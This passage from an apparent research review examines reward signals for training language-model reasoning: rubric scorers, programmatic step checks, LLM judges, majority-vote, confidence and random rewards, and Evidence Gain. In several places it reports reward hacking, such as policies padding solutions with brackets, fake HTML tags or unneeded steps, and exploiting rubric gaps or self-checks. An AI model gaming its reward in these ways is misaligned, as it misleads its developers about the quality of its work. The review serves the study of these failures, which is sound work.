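$$R = 1 - \frac{|s_{\text{predicted}} - s_{\text{Gemini}}|}{10}$$

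A score two points away from Gemini's therefore earned a reward of 0.8. The resulting Rubric Reward Model takes a question, its rubric and a solution as input. During training on mathematics, its score divided by ten replaced the outcome reward entirely, so a nearly complete solution with a slip at the end could earn more than a correct answer reached by luck.

This scorer recognised lucky answers better than two alternatives. It reached an F1 of 0.69, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A Qwen3-4B model that received only the list of error types reached 0.55, and an existing PRM reached 0.38. The scorer's marks also tracked soundness. Among correct answers, 98.2% of those it scored zero were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks, even before any training pressure.

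Training on these scores produced large gains. Mang and colleagues measured Verified Pass@1024, which, like CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if a judge also accepts the reasoning. On AIME 2024 it was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the one trained on rubrics. Ordinary Pass@1024 was also higher for the rubric-trained model, at about 84% compared with about 58%. The rubric-trained model was ahead on all four benchmarks at every number of attempts.

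The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the rubrics, so it might have favoured the model that learned from them. A human check found no sign of this. Of the solutions that people had found unsound, Gemini accepted 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the other model. It was more often too strict, rejecting about 17% of the solutions that people had accepted.

The improvement looks smaller when measured by the same human labels. People judged the solutions unsound for 152 of the outcome-trained model's 403 correct answers (38%) and 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 (33%). Rubric training produced 304 correct answers with sound solutions, compared with 251 for outcome training.

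The reported 71% fall in Miracle Steps, from 175 cases to 50, also needs care because the count left out every solution to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Mang and colleagues explain that a rubric reward could not have corrected those cases anyway. But a model that had learned to satisfy the rubric with bad reasoning would produce such cases, so the count may understate the rubric-trained model's Miracle Steps. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

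### How much of the gain comes from the stronger model

The outcome-trained model learned from answers alone, while the rubric-trained model also benefited from Gemini's knowledge of how to solve each problem, so any method that passed on this knowledge might have helped. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the stronger teacher. The obvious test would be to have Gemini score solutions without a rubric, but they rejected it as too expensive. They estimated that scoring ten solutions of 20 steps each would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem, compared with one call to write a rubric.

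That comparison understates the computation that rubrics require. Gemini also had to score the sample solutions used to train the 4B marker, and it could have scored whole solutions without rubrics in the same way, with about ten calls per problem instead of 200. This experiment seems feasible, and without it, it remains unclear whether the rubric format is justified.

Relying on a stronger model also limits where the method can be used. The researchers discarded problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference, about a tenth of their sample. A developer training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use. Rubrics are also hardest to write for the hardest problems, where lucky answers do the most damage.

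A single score for the whole solution also gives right and wrong steps the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2% of the steps in correct solutions were wrong, while 49.9% of the steps in incorrect solutions were right. Its method matches rubric criteria to individual steps and rewards each step separately, and it outperformed the reinforcement learning baselines on six reasoning benchmarks.

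### Letting a program check the steps

In some subjects, a program can check intermediate claims without help from a stronger language model. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, Verifiable Process Supervision, and tests it mainly on chess. The model sees a position, analyses several candidate moves and picks one. The method checks the analysis against facts from Stockfish, a very strong chess program.

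Free-form reasoning is hard for a program to read, so the researchers first trained the model to imitate 10,000 analyses that followed a fixed template. For each candidate move, the template states whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play would probably continue, and the resulting chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{move}} + \sum_k w_k r_k$$

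Here $R_{\text{move}}$ is the estimated chance of winning after the chosen move, $r_k$ scores one type of claim from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. Claims about captures and checks are either right or wrong. A stated chance of winning gets full credit within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure and none beyond 10 points, and the credit falls linearly in between. If Stockfish gives 82% and the model writes 87%, the claim scores about 0.5.

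The weights change during training. The program keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of the score for each type of claim and sets $w_k$ in proportion to $e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$, so the types that the model gets wrong count for more. $T$ controls how sharply the weights differ, and a minimum weight keeps the other types from shrinking to almost nothing. Recognising checks soon became easy, and its weight fell to the minimum. Predicting the continuation stayed difficult and received the largest weight.

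| Model | Training | Correct move | Error in chance of winning | Chosen move agrees with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Template only | 21.2% | 31 points | 96.1% |
| | Template, then move reward | 53.4% | 45 points | 72.1% |
| | Template, then checked claims too | 53.6% | 22 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Template only | 21.5% | 35 points | 97.8% |
| | Template, then move reward | 54.1% | 73 points | 31.2% |
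| | Template, then checked claims too | 54.5% | 29 points | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move made the models much better at chess but their written analyses worse. After that training, the Llama model usually didn't choose the move its own analysis rated highest. The error figures somewhat exaggerate the decline because a missing claim counts as a 100-point error, so a model that only stopped writing estimates would look very inaccurate.

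Checking the claims made the analyses more accurate but hardly changed the choice of moves. Similarly, in a smaller test on grade-school mathematics with Qwen3-0.6B, the share of correct calculations in the text rose from 65.8% to 90.5%, while accuracy on final answers only went from 76.0% to 76.3%. The models may have been choosing their answers by a process that the text did not reflect, in which case improving the text would not improve the answers. The arithmetic check also ignores whether a calculation is relevant. A policy could exploit this by adding unnecessary calculations, much as Palandye and colleagues' model padded its solutions with extra steps to earn step rewards.

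Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, had an even more complete check. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams of which quantity depends on which, so a program could compare every step of a solution with the true diagram. Their main reward was a mixture,

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{process}}$$

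and they also tried a strict version that paid for a correct answer only when every step was right. Adding the process check improved single-attempt success by 4–5% on problems longer than any in training. Their definition of success requires correct steps as well as a correct answer, however, so part of this gain may be in the steps alone. The models were also tiny, at 100 million parameters, and had seen nothing but problems of this type.

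### Using a large model as the checker

Most mathematics and science has no equivalent of the chess engine Stockfish to check solutions. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general language model can do this. People labelled responses to 2,500 university-level science and engineering questions and found that 16.98% of the responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. To build the benchmark, the researchers had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judge each candidate solution eight times and kept only the solutions on which its verdicts disagreed. Eighteen experts then labelled the answer and the reasoning in each of the 2,530 solutions in the final set.

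All eight models in the comparison missed more than half of the lucky answers in this set. GPT-OSS-120B did best, identifying 45.92%, while CompassVerifier, a model designed to compare answers, identified 4.66%. GPT-OSS-120B would probably score higher on ordinary solutions, since the benchmark consists of cases where it was uncertain.

In one run of the training experiment, GPT-OSS-120B checked only the final answer. In the other, it checked the reasoning too, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if both passed and 0 otherwise. Because the same model checked solutions in both runs, the comparison is better than Mang and colleagues' at isolating the effect of judging the reasoning.

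| Test | 8B model, answer only | 8B model, with reasoning | 14B model, answer only | 14B model, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 21.0% | 29.6% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 21.6% | 30.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 26.9% | 31.0% | 41.3% | 31.6% |
| Average of seven tests | 37.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 47.1% |

The gains are substantial, except on SuperGPQA, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge, where the larger model dropped nearly ten points. They also show that a checker can be useful even if it misses many lucky answers. In terms of Wen and colleagues' theorem, each lucky answer the checker catches lowers the success rate of unsound reasoning and widens the advantage of sound reasoning. But Wang, Guo and colleagues measured only the trained models' accuracy, so it is unknown whether the models' reasoning became sounder.

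The researchers also trained models with five different checkers and found that a checker's score on PRIME closely predicted the result, with an R² above 0.92. This correlation rests on only five data points, and the stronger checkers are likely also better at comparing answers.

### What model judges reward by mistake

Kim and colleagues also tried a model judge as an alternative to their programmed chess checks. GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model, scored each analysis for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, and these scores became the process reward. Two other models rated the resulting model's analyses on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave them an average of 2.25, compared with 3.42 for analyses from the model trained with the programmed checks. Gemini 3 Flash's averages were 2.65 and 3.50.

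The same two raters gave slightly higher scores, about 2.7, to a Qwen3-8B model trained on moves alone, so the judge's reward apparently did not improve the scores from other judges. Kim and colleagues noticed that the model trained with the judge's reward often wrote as if thinking aloud, and they suggest that GPT-4o-mini scored this self-questioning as if it were careful reasoning. They did not test this explanation, and a stronger judge might have done better.

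*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple way to describe the problem. It writes a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking means that training increases $B$. A bias that adds the same amount to every rollout does no harm under GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. As with the faulty answer checkers, the danger lies in a pattern, here features that differ from one rollout to the next and reliably please the judge.

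Weak judges can have crude biases. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a training run on grade-school math in which the judge was a 1.5B model that was given the correct answer to each problem. The judge's scores rose sharply while real accuracy peaked early, because the policy learned to fill its solutions with brackets and invented HTML tags. Penalties on how training changed the policy prevented the worst of this.

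Judges are also more likely to accept a flawed solution when its answer is correct, which is a more serious bias when the goal is to reward sound reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on solutions from PRM800K that people had marked as containing errors. The model detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with correct answers.

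Yeadon and colleagues showed that giving the judge the reference answer does not help it detect false steps in solutions with correct answers. Eight models judged the physics solutions with and without the reference answer. On those solutions, detection fell by 8 percentage points when the judge had the reference answer, a change within the margin of error. Detection rose by 30 points on solutions with wrong conclusions, which a judge can reject by comparing the two answers.

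In a further test, Yeadon and colleagues gave seven of the judges a false reference answer that matched the mistaken conclusion of a flawed solution. The judges' rate of reporting an error was 66 points lower than with the true reference. They also withdrew over half of the diagnoses in which they had previously found the exact faulty step. Even the strongest judges were affected, so a high score in ordinary tests does not guarantee that a judge is checking the argument. This matters for RLVR, where a reference answer is always available and a checker such as the one in *PRIME* receives it with every solution.

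Prompting a model to check proofs more strictly can reduce missed errors, but it may also make the model reject correct proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models miss errors in proofs more often than frontier models do, by 13.3 percentage points on average, sometimes because they repeat the flawed argument and approve it. One strict prompt brought missed errors close to zero for most models, but the data could not show whether the models had found the real errors or had just rejected most proofs.

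Better judging cannot fix an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its untrained version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when judges of the same class compared overall quality without a rubric. The trained model had met the listed criteria but become worse in ways the rubric left out, such as precision and conciseness. Using a panel of judges does not solve the problem either if its members share a weakness. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that doubts shared by a panel of judges turned into refusals in the model they trained.

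Developers can at least watch for the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from another model family to score the policy every 20 training steps, alongside the judge that supplies the reward. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the policy is learning to exploit the judge that rewards it, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge gives higher scores.

### What these graders cost

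Human labels are still the more expensive option. Mang and colleagues paid their annotators $27.50 an hour. If marking one solution takes ten minutes, which is only a guess, labeling the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K would cost about $340,000 at that rate. Having people grade solutions during reinforcement learning would cost far more. Kim and colleagues' chess training used about 307,000 rollouts, which would take some 51,000 hours to grade at the same pace.

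Spending more on step labels would not make them certain either. When Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a debate between two language models, the labels matched on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same step only 51% of the time. In an earlier trial, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time.

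| Grader | Work before training | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| PRM from human labels | People mark tens of thousands of solutions | The PRM reads every rollout |
| Rubric scorer (Mang and colleagues) | Gemini writes a rubric for each problem and scores sample solutions, which then train a 4B model | The 4B model reads every rollout |
| Small model judge (Kim and colleagues) | Scoring instructions | About 25% more time |
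| Program check (Kim and colleagues) | Template solutions, and engine analysis of every position | About 3% more time |

The program check takes so little compute because Stockfish analyses the positions in advance, and the 3% figure excludes that work. Where such a program exists, other signals can save little compute. In open-ended mathematics, the alternatives to a proxy signal are a small judge that adds about a quarter to training time and a 4B scorer that depends on a stronger model. A proxy signal would easily take less compute than either if the model in training could supply it.

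## Rewards from the model's own confidence and agreement

During training, it takes almost no extra computation to measure how often a model's rollouts agree on an answer, or the probability the model assigns to its own text. Either measurement can serve as a reward without step labels or even a known answer. Researchers who use these rewards assume that a model is usually right when it is consistent or confident.

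### The formulas

A majority-vote reward treats the most common answer among $N$ rollouts as if it were correct:

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ gives the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Certainty rewards score the generated text itself. For a rollout of $n$ tokens, let $\pi_t$ be the model's probabilities for token $t$, given everything before it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the main versions of these rewards.

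| Reward | Formula | Highest when |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t(y_t)$ | The whole text is probable |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \log \pi_t(y_t)$ | The typical token is probable |
| Negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t H(\pi_t)$ | Few next tokens seem possible |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel \pi_t)$ | The probabilities are far from uniform |

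Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_t$ is from $U$, which gives every token the same probability.

Surface rewards are even cruder. A format reward is 1 if the text has a final answer in the required box, whatever the answer is. A length reward might be $1 - n/n_{\max}$, which favours short solutions, or $n/n_{\max}$, which favours long ones.

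### When most rollouts share a mistake

Suppose a model is asked for the average speed of a car that drives to a town at 60 km/h and returns by the same road at 40 km/h. The answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends longer on the slow leg, but a tempting mistake is to average the two speeds and get 50.

| Rollouts | Trace | Answer | Advantage, majority vote | Advantage, known answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
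| 1–5 | Averages the two speeds | 50 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 6, 7 | Divides total distance by total time | 48 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 8 | Same method, with a slip | 46 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote reinforces the mistake and discourages the only two sound traces. Wen and colleagues' theorem still applies to this reward, but it now requires sound traces to reach the most popular answer more often than unsound ones do. In this group, five of the six unsound traces reach that answer and neither of the sound ones does.

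Repeated updates make the majority larger. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the best policy for one round of training gives it the probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. With $\lambda = 1$, two full rounds would take the answer 50 from 63% to 82% and then to 92%. Real updates go only part of the way. He and colleagues prove that $p$ nevertheless approaches 1, provided that the majority answer never changes and its probability rises at every step.

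Their result also shows that traces leading to the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another. If a third of them reached that answer by luck before training, a third still do afterward. Rewarding the majority answer therefore doesn't favor sound reasoning over luck, even when that answer is correct.

### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the model's majority vote worked as well as or better than rewarding correct answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the model's accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising. They tuned four settings across five rewards, but nearly every run eventually got worse, and the most stable settings only delayed the collapse until about step 1,000.

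How the models collapsed depended on the reward formula. Longer texts are less probable, so the probability reward taught the model to write overly brief answers. Taking an average removes that bias but favors repetition, because repeated text is very easy to predict. Models trained on average log-probability or negative entropy filled their solutions with repeated text. Those trained on self-certainty or majority voting declined more slowly.

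To see how training affects a single question, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems, with average log-probability as the reward. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. The researchers call this limit the confidence-correctness ceiling, meaning that such rewards help only to the extent that the model's confidence already tracks correctness.

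Training on small sets avoided the collapse. Over 600 steps, majority voting stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems and failed on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces the collapse to a direction shared by updates on different problems. Removing that direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again. Majority voting may therefore be safe for adapting a model to a small set of questions. In He and colleagues' test on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up.

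Among seven models tested by He and colleagues, those that collapsed later in majority-vote training also gained more from ordinary RLVR, apart from one tie. The researchers define the Model Collapse Step as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct answers. OLMo-2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, collapsed first, at step 34, and gained only 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from ordinary RLVR. Qwen3-8B-Base lasted until step 383 and gained 17.1 points. Finding the order of collapse took less than a fifth of the tokens of an ordinary training run. However, five of the seven models came from the Qwen family. The researchers also say that the measure needs no correct answers, but the definition they tested compares rewards with correct answers.

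They propose getting past the ceiling by having the model check its own work on tasks where checking is easier than solving. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, rewards based on the model's own checks worked much better than rewards based on average log-probability. The policy began to exploit the checks around step 200, but the checks then became accurate again. Checking a sum is far easier than checking a derivation, however, and *PRIME* showed that even strong judges miss many lucky answers when checking derivations.

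### Why some models tolerate weak rewards

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. A general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

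The same split appeared when the rewards were correct but scarce. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, of models trained on eight mathematics problems with known answers, measured up to the step where the training reward levelled off.

| Model | Reward levels off at step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
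| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama memorised the eight answers while Qwen learned something more general. They also replaced some true answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen kept its gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, whereas Llama declined once half were wrong. Llama's training reward in mathematics hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, so Llama apparently learned false answers about as easily as true ones.

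They favour unsound reasoning as the explanation. When Llama answered mathematics problems correctly, a model judge rated its reasoning as sound, or "faithful" in the paper's terms, much less often than Qwen's. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the problem.

To test the idea, the researchers trained some copies of Llama-3.2-3B to imitate full reasoning traces for 43,500 problems, and others to imitate only the final solutions to the same problems, before reinforcement learning. The copies trained on traces reasoned more soundly, and only they improved substantially when reinforcement learning used just eight problems or rewarded agreement with the majority vote. Training the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand strengthened the effect.

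The experiment shows that preparation matters a great deal, but it does not isolate the effect of sound reasoning, because imitating long traces also teaches a model more mathematics. The researchers also used labels to select only traces with correct final answers, so the later training without labels still depended on them indirectly.

### Random rewards

Some of these results are hard to explain by reward quality. He and colleagues' model improved on AIME 2024 even when trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had already reported an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

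| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote of the original model | 27.1 |
| Match with a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, 1 or 0 with equal chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems on which the majority vote was wrong, then rewarded the model for agreeing with that vote. Training on these wrong votes worked nearly as well as training on the full set of votes. Testing only majority voting could therefore have made agreement look like an excellent guide to good reasoning.

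The effect was much weaker for other models and on newer questions. OLMo-2-7B made significant gains only with rewards for correct answers, and random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than any of the models, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The other rewards changed its accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

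Much of the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run it. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and in 28.0% of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score by 28.6 points. According to *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same work, a prompt unrelated to the task added 19.4 points, almost as much as training on random rewards.

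### How noise can help

A random reward favours no rollout on average, so something else must explain why training on it can improve a model. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can usefully change a token's probability. With the usual 20% limit, a token at 0.85 can fall only to 0.68 before clipping applies, but its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore limits only decreases for such a token, which makes the model's already likely habits likelier. When the researchers turned clipping off, whether the model improved depended on chance.

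Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found nearly the reverse. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it, and clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. A Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 also improved on random rewards, so they argue that what matters is a model's strength on the training problems. If $n_c$ of $G$ rollouts are correct, they calculate the expected loss of useful signal as

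$$\frac{n_c(G - n_c)}{G}$$

For 16 rollouts, this is 4 when half are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are. But the formula also gives the total signal that correct rewards would have provided. It explains why a strong model loses less from random rewards, but not why it improves.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the model had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both scored zero. The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards brought steady improvement. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also disappeared when they tested the untrained model without its chat template, the standard formatting around a question.

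Memorised answers cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2-7B with random rewards, starting from many checkpoints in its original training, and tested it on newly generated word problems. At the end of general pretraining, random rewards raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and correct rewards raised it by 79.5. Slightly later, after the model had begun a stage with more specialised material, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. That average came from four of the eight runs, which rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. But the gain exceeded ten points at only three of the twelve checkpoints in that stage, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points at the worst one.

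In a further test, Mao and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same rollouts with the same random rewards, and the later version still gained more. This result counts against any explanation based only on how many rollouts were correct. It also suggests that the later version had abilities it was not yet using reliably, which almost any training on the task could bring out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, describes the cause as unsettled.

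### Controls for other signals

Whatever the mechanism, higher accuracy after training on a signal is poor evidence that the signal measures reasoning quality, because random rewards can also raise accuracy. Shao and colleagues recommend testing a signal on several model families and comparing it with random and format rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one with a good prompt. The table combines these checks with others that follow from the experiments above. Only the last row concerns reasoning directly, while the other rows help establish whether the signal improved the answers at all.

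| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Random and format rewards in the same set-up | Gains that almost any reward would bring |
| The signal's own scores, shuffled among rollouts | Gains from the spread of scores rather than from which rollouts get them |
| The untrained model with its best prompt | Gains from learning the test's format |
| A model family other than Qwen | Habits peculiar to one family |
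| Problems newer than the model, or freshly generated | Recall of published answers |
| Several runs, continued well past the peak | Lucky runs and late collapse |
| Soundness of correct solutions, from a judge that played no part in the reward | Better answers without better reasoning |

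## Evidence Gain, which scores a solution by its value as an example

Mei and colleagues propose a signal that depends on how a solution affects the model's handling of other questions, unlike majority votes and certainty rewards. They place the solution in the prompt as a demonstration and measure how much better the model then predicts good solutions to other problems. They assume that better reasoning makes a better demonstration, because a confused solution, even one with the right answer, offers less that the model can reuse on new problems than a coherent one does. They call a solution's value as a demonstration its Demonstration Utility, and the number that estimates it Evidence Gain.

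The basic measurement predates Evidence Gain. *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning* (Li and Qiu, 2023) used a similar score to choose good examples for prompts. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes that score as the difference in prediction probability with and without the example. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have selected training data by how much each example, used as a demonstration, improved a model's predictions on a fixed set of texts. Mei and colleagues apply this kind of score to a model's own solutions and treat it as a measure of reasoning quality.

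### The formula

Let $q$ be a question and $r$ a solution that the model has written. The calculation also needs a set $\mathcal{E}$ of references, each made up of another question $e_q$ and a good solution $e_r$. If $\pi$ is the policy, the Evidence Gain of the solution is

$$\Delta(q,r) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mathcal{E}}\left[\log \pi(e_r \mid q, r, e_q) - \log \pi(e_r \mid e_q)\right]$$

The first term is the log-probability of a reference solution when $q$ and $r$ come before its question. The second is its log-probability without them, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the references. The model does not have to write anything new, because the formula uses only the probabilities it gives to existing text.

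This table compares two of the correct solutions to 16/64 from the first section, one that divides top and bottom by 16 and one that crosses out the sixes. The log-probabilities are invented.

| Reference solution | No demonstration | After dividing by 16 | After crossing out the sixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a linear equation | −90 | −84 | −88 |
| Finds a probability with two dice | −120 | −115 | −121 |
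| Finds the area of a triangle | −150 | −146 | −148 |
| Average gain | | +5 | +1 |

The sound solution raises the three log-probabilities by 6, 5 and 4 nats, so its Evidence Gain is the average, 5 nats. The lucky one changes them by +2, −1 and +2 nats, so its Evidence Gain is 1. A gain of 5 nats makes a reference about 148 times as probable, but spread evenly over 300 tokens, it raises the probability of each by only about 1.7%.

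These made-up numbers favour the sound solution only because they were chosen to. The formula has no term for whether crossing out digits is legitimate. If the lucky solution had numbered steps and a layout like the references', and the sound one were muddled, the lucky one could easily score higher.

Averaging over many references is meant to stop a solution from scoring well just because it resembles one of them, but it can't remove the effect of traits all the references share, such as writing style. The question also affects the score, since $q$ goes into the prompt along with $r$. If most of the references are about algebra, a mediocre solution to an algebra question might score higher than an excellent solution to a geometry question. Comparing solutions to the same question avoids that problem.

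### Agreement with a judge's scores

Mei and colleagues tested the measure on two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's traces. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics questions. The researchers kept only the solutions with correct final answers, 12,251 from the smaller model and 16,910 from the larger one. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave each of these an overall quality score from 1 to 5.

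For the references, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 solve 100 further questions. R1 writes a long draft and then a polished explanation of its solution, and the researchers used only the explanation.

Average Evidence Gain rose with the quality score for both models. The 7B model's gains were much larger and positive at every quality level, which Mei and colleagues attribute to its stronger in-context learning. A score is therefore useful only for ranking solutions under the same model.

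They compared this ranking with those from three signals that are easier to compute. The table gives each signal's rank correlation with the judge's scores, where 1 means the two put the solutions in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

| Signal | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the solution | −0.147 | −0.161 |
| Log-probability of the solution | 0.129 | 0.178 |
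| Answer matches the majority vote | 0.079 | 0.109 |
| Evidence Gain | 0.405 | 0.444 |

Evidence Gain is clearly the best of the four, but it agrees only moderately with the judge. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, correlations of this size would mean that they agreed on which of two random solutions was better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The comparison with majority voting is not very informative. All correct solutions to a question have the same answer, so either all of them match the majority or none do, and the vote can't rank them. Its small positive correlations must come from differences between questions, probably because a model writes better solutions to questions it usually gets right.

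This shows that the published correlations pool solutions to different questions, which could also inflate the figures for Evidence Gain. An easy question might lead to a clean solution that the judge scores highly and also happen to make a helpful demonstration. But GRPO compares rollouts on a single question, so training depends on how well the measure ranks correct solutions to the same question. Mei and colleagues do not report this.

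Evidence Gain is also slow to compute. Scoring about 12,000 solutions against 100 references took roughly 80 hours on an Nvidia H800 processor, or about 24 seconds per solution. Mei and colleagues consider this too slow to do for every rollout, so they designed their training method, In-Context RLVR, to get the same effect without calculating the score.

### What the judge counted as quality

The correlations are only as meaningful as the judge's scores. The grading prompt lists eight dimensions: repetition, redundancy, logical consistency, relevance, whether the answer comes from the reasoning, rigour, clarity and completeness. Several of these concern conciseness and readability more than soundness. The prompt also includes a warning about frequent use of "wait" or "hold on", and an instruction to be strict with reasoning that "wanders, second-guesses itself" or reaches the answer through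 messy exploration. The entry for logical consistency covers backtracking as well as contradictions.

A solution that tries a method, finds an error and starts again can still end with a complete and valid argument, so backtracking does not necessarily make the reasoning unsound. Unsound reasoning can also be short and confidently worded, as when a solution contains a Miracle Step, in which the correct answer appears without justification. The judge is prompted to look for answers without a clear derivation, which covers Miracle Steps, but its single score combines them with backtracking.

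The argument is also partly circular. Mei and colleagues want to show that good reasoning makes good demonstrations, but their definition of good reasoning already includes being a good demonstration. One criterion in the prompt is whether the reasoning would be "valuable as a learning reference", and the description of a score of 4 includes being suitable as a reference. Part of the correlation may therefore just be agreement between two estimates of teaching value.

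Results for the separate dimensions, available for the 1.5B model, are inconclusive. All eight correlations with Evidence Gain were positive, from 0.27 to 0.45. Mei and colleagues discuss these four.

| Dimension | Average score out of 5 | Correlation with Evidence Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 2.99 | 0.45 |
| Relevance | 3.66 | 0.43 |
| Answer comes from the reasoning | 4.57 | 0.32 |
| Completeness | 3.99 | 0.27 |

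Clarity has the strongest correlation and completeness the weakest, as one would expect from a measure of presentation. Mei and colleagues suggest another explanation: solutions with correct answers are usually complete, so their completeness scores vary little and leave less for any signal to predict, while their clarity scores vary a great deal. This is plausible, especially for the third row, where most solutions scored near the top. It works less well for completeness, whose average score was only a third of a point above that of relevance. The averages alone can't settle the question because they don't show how widely the scores varied.

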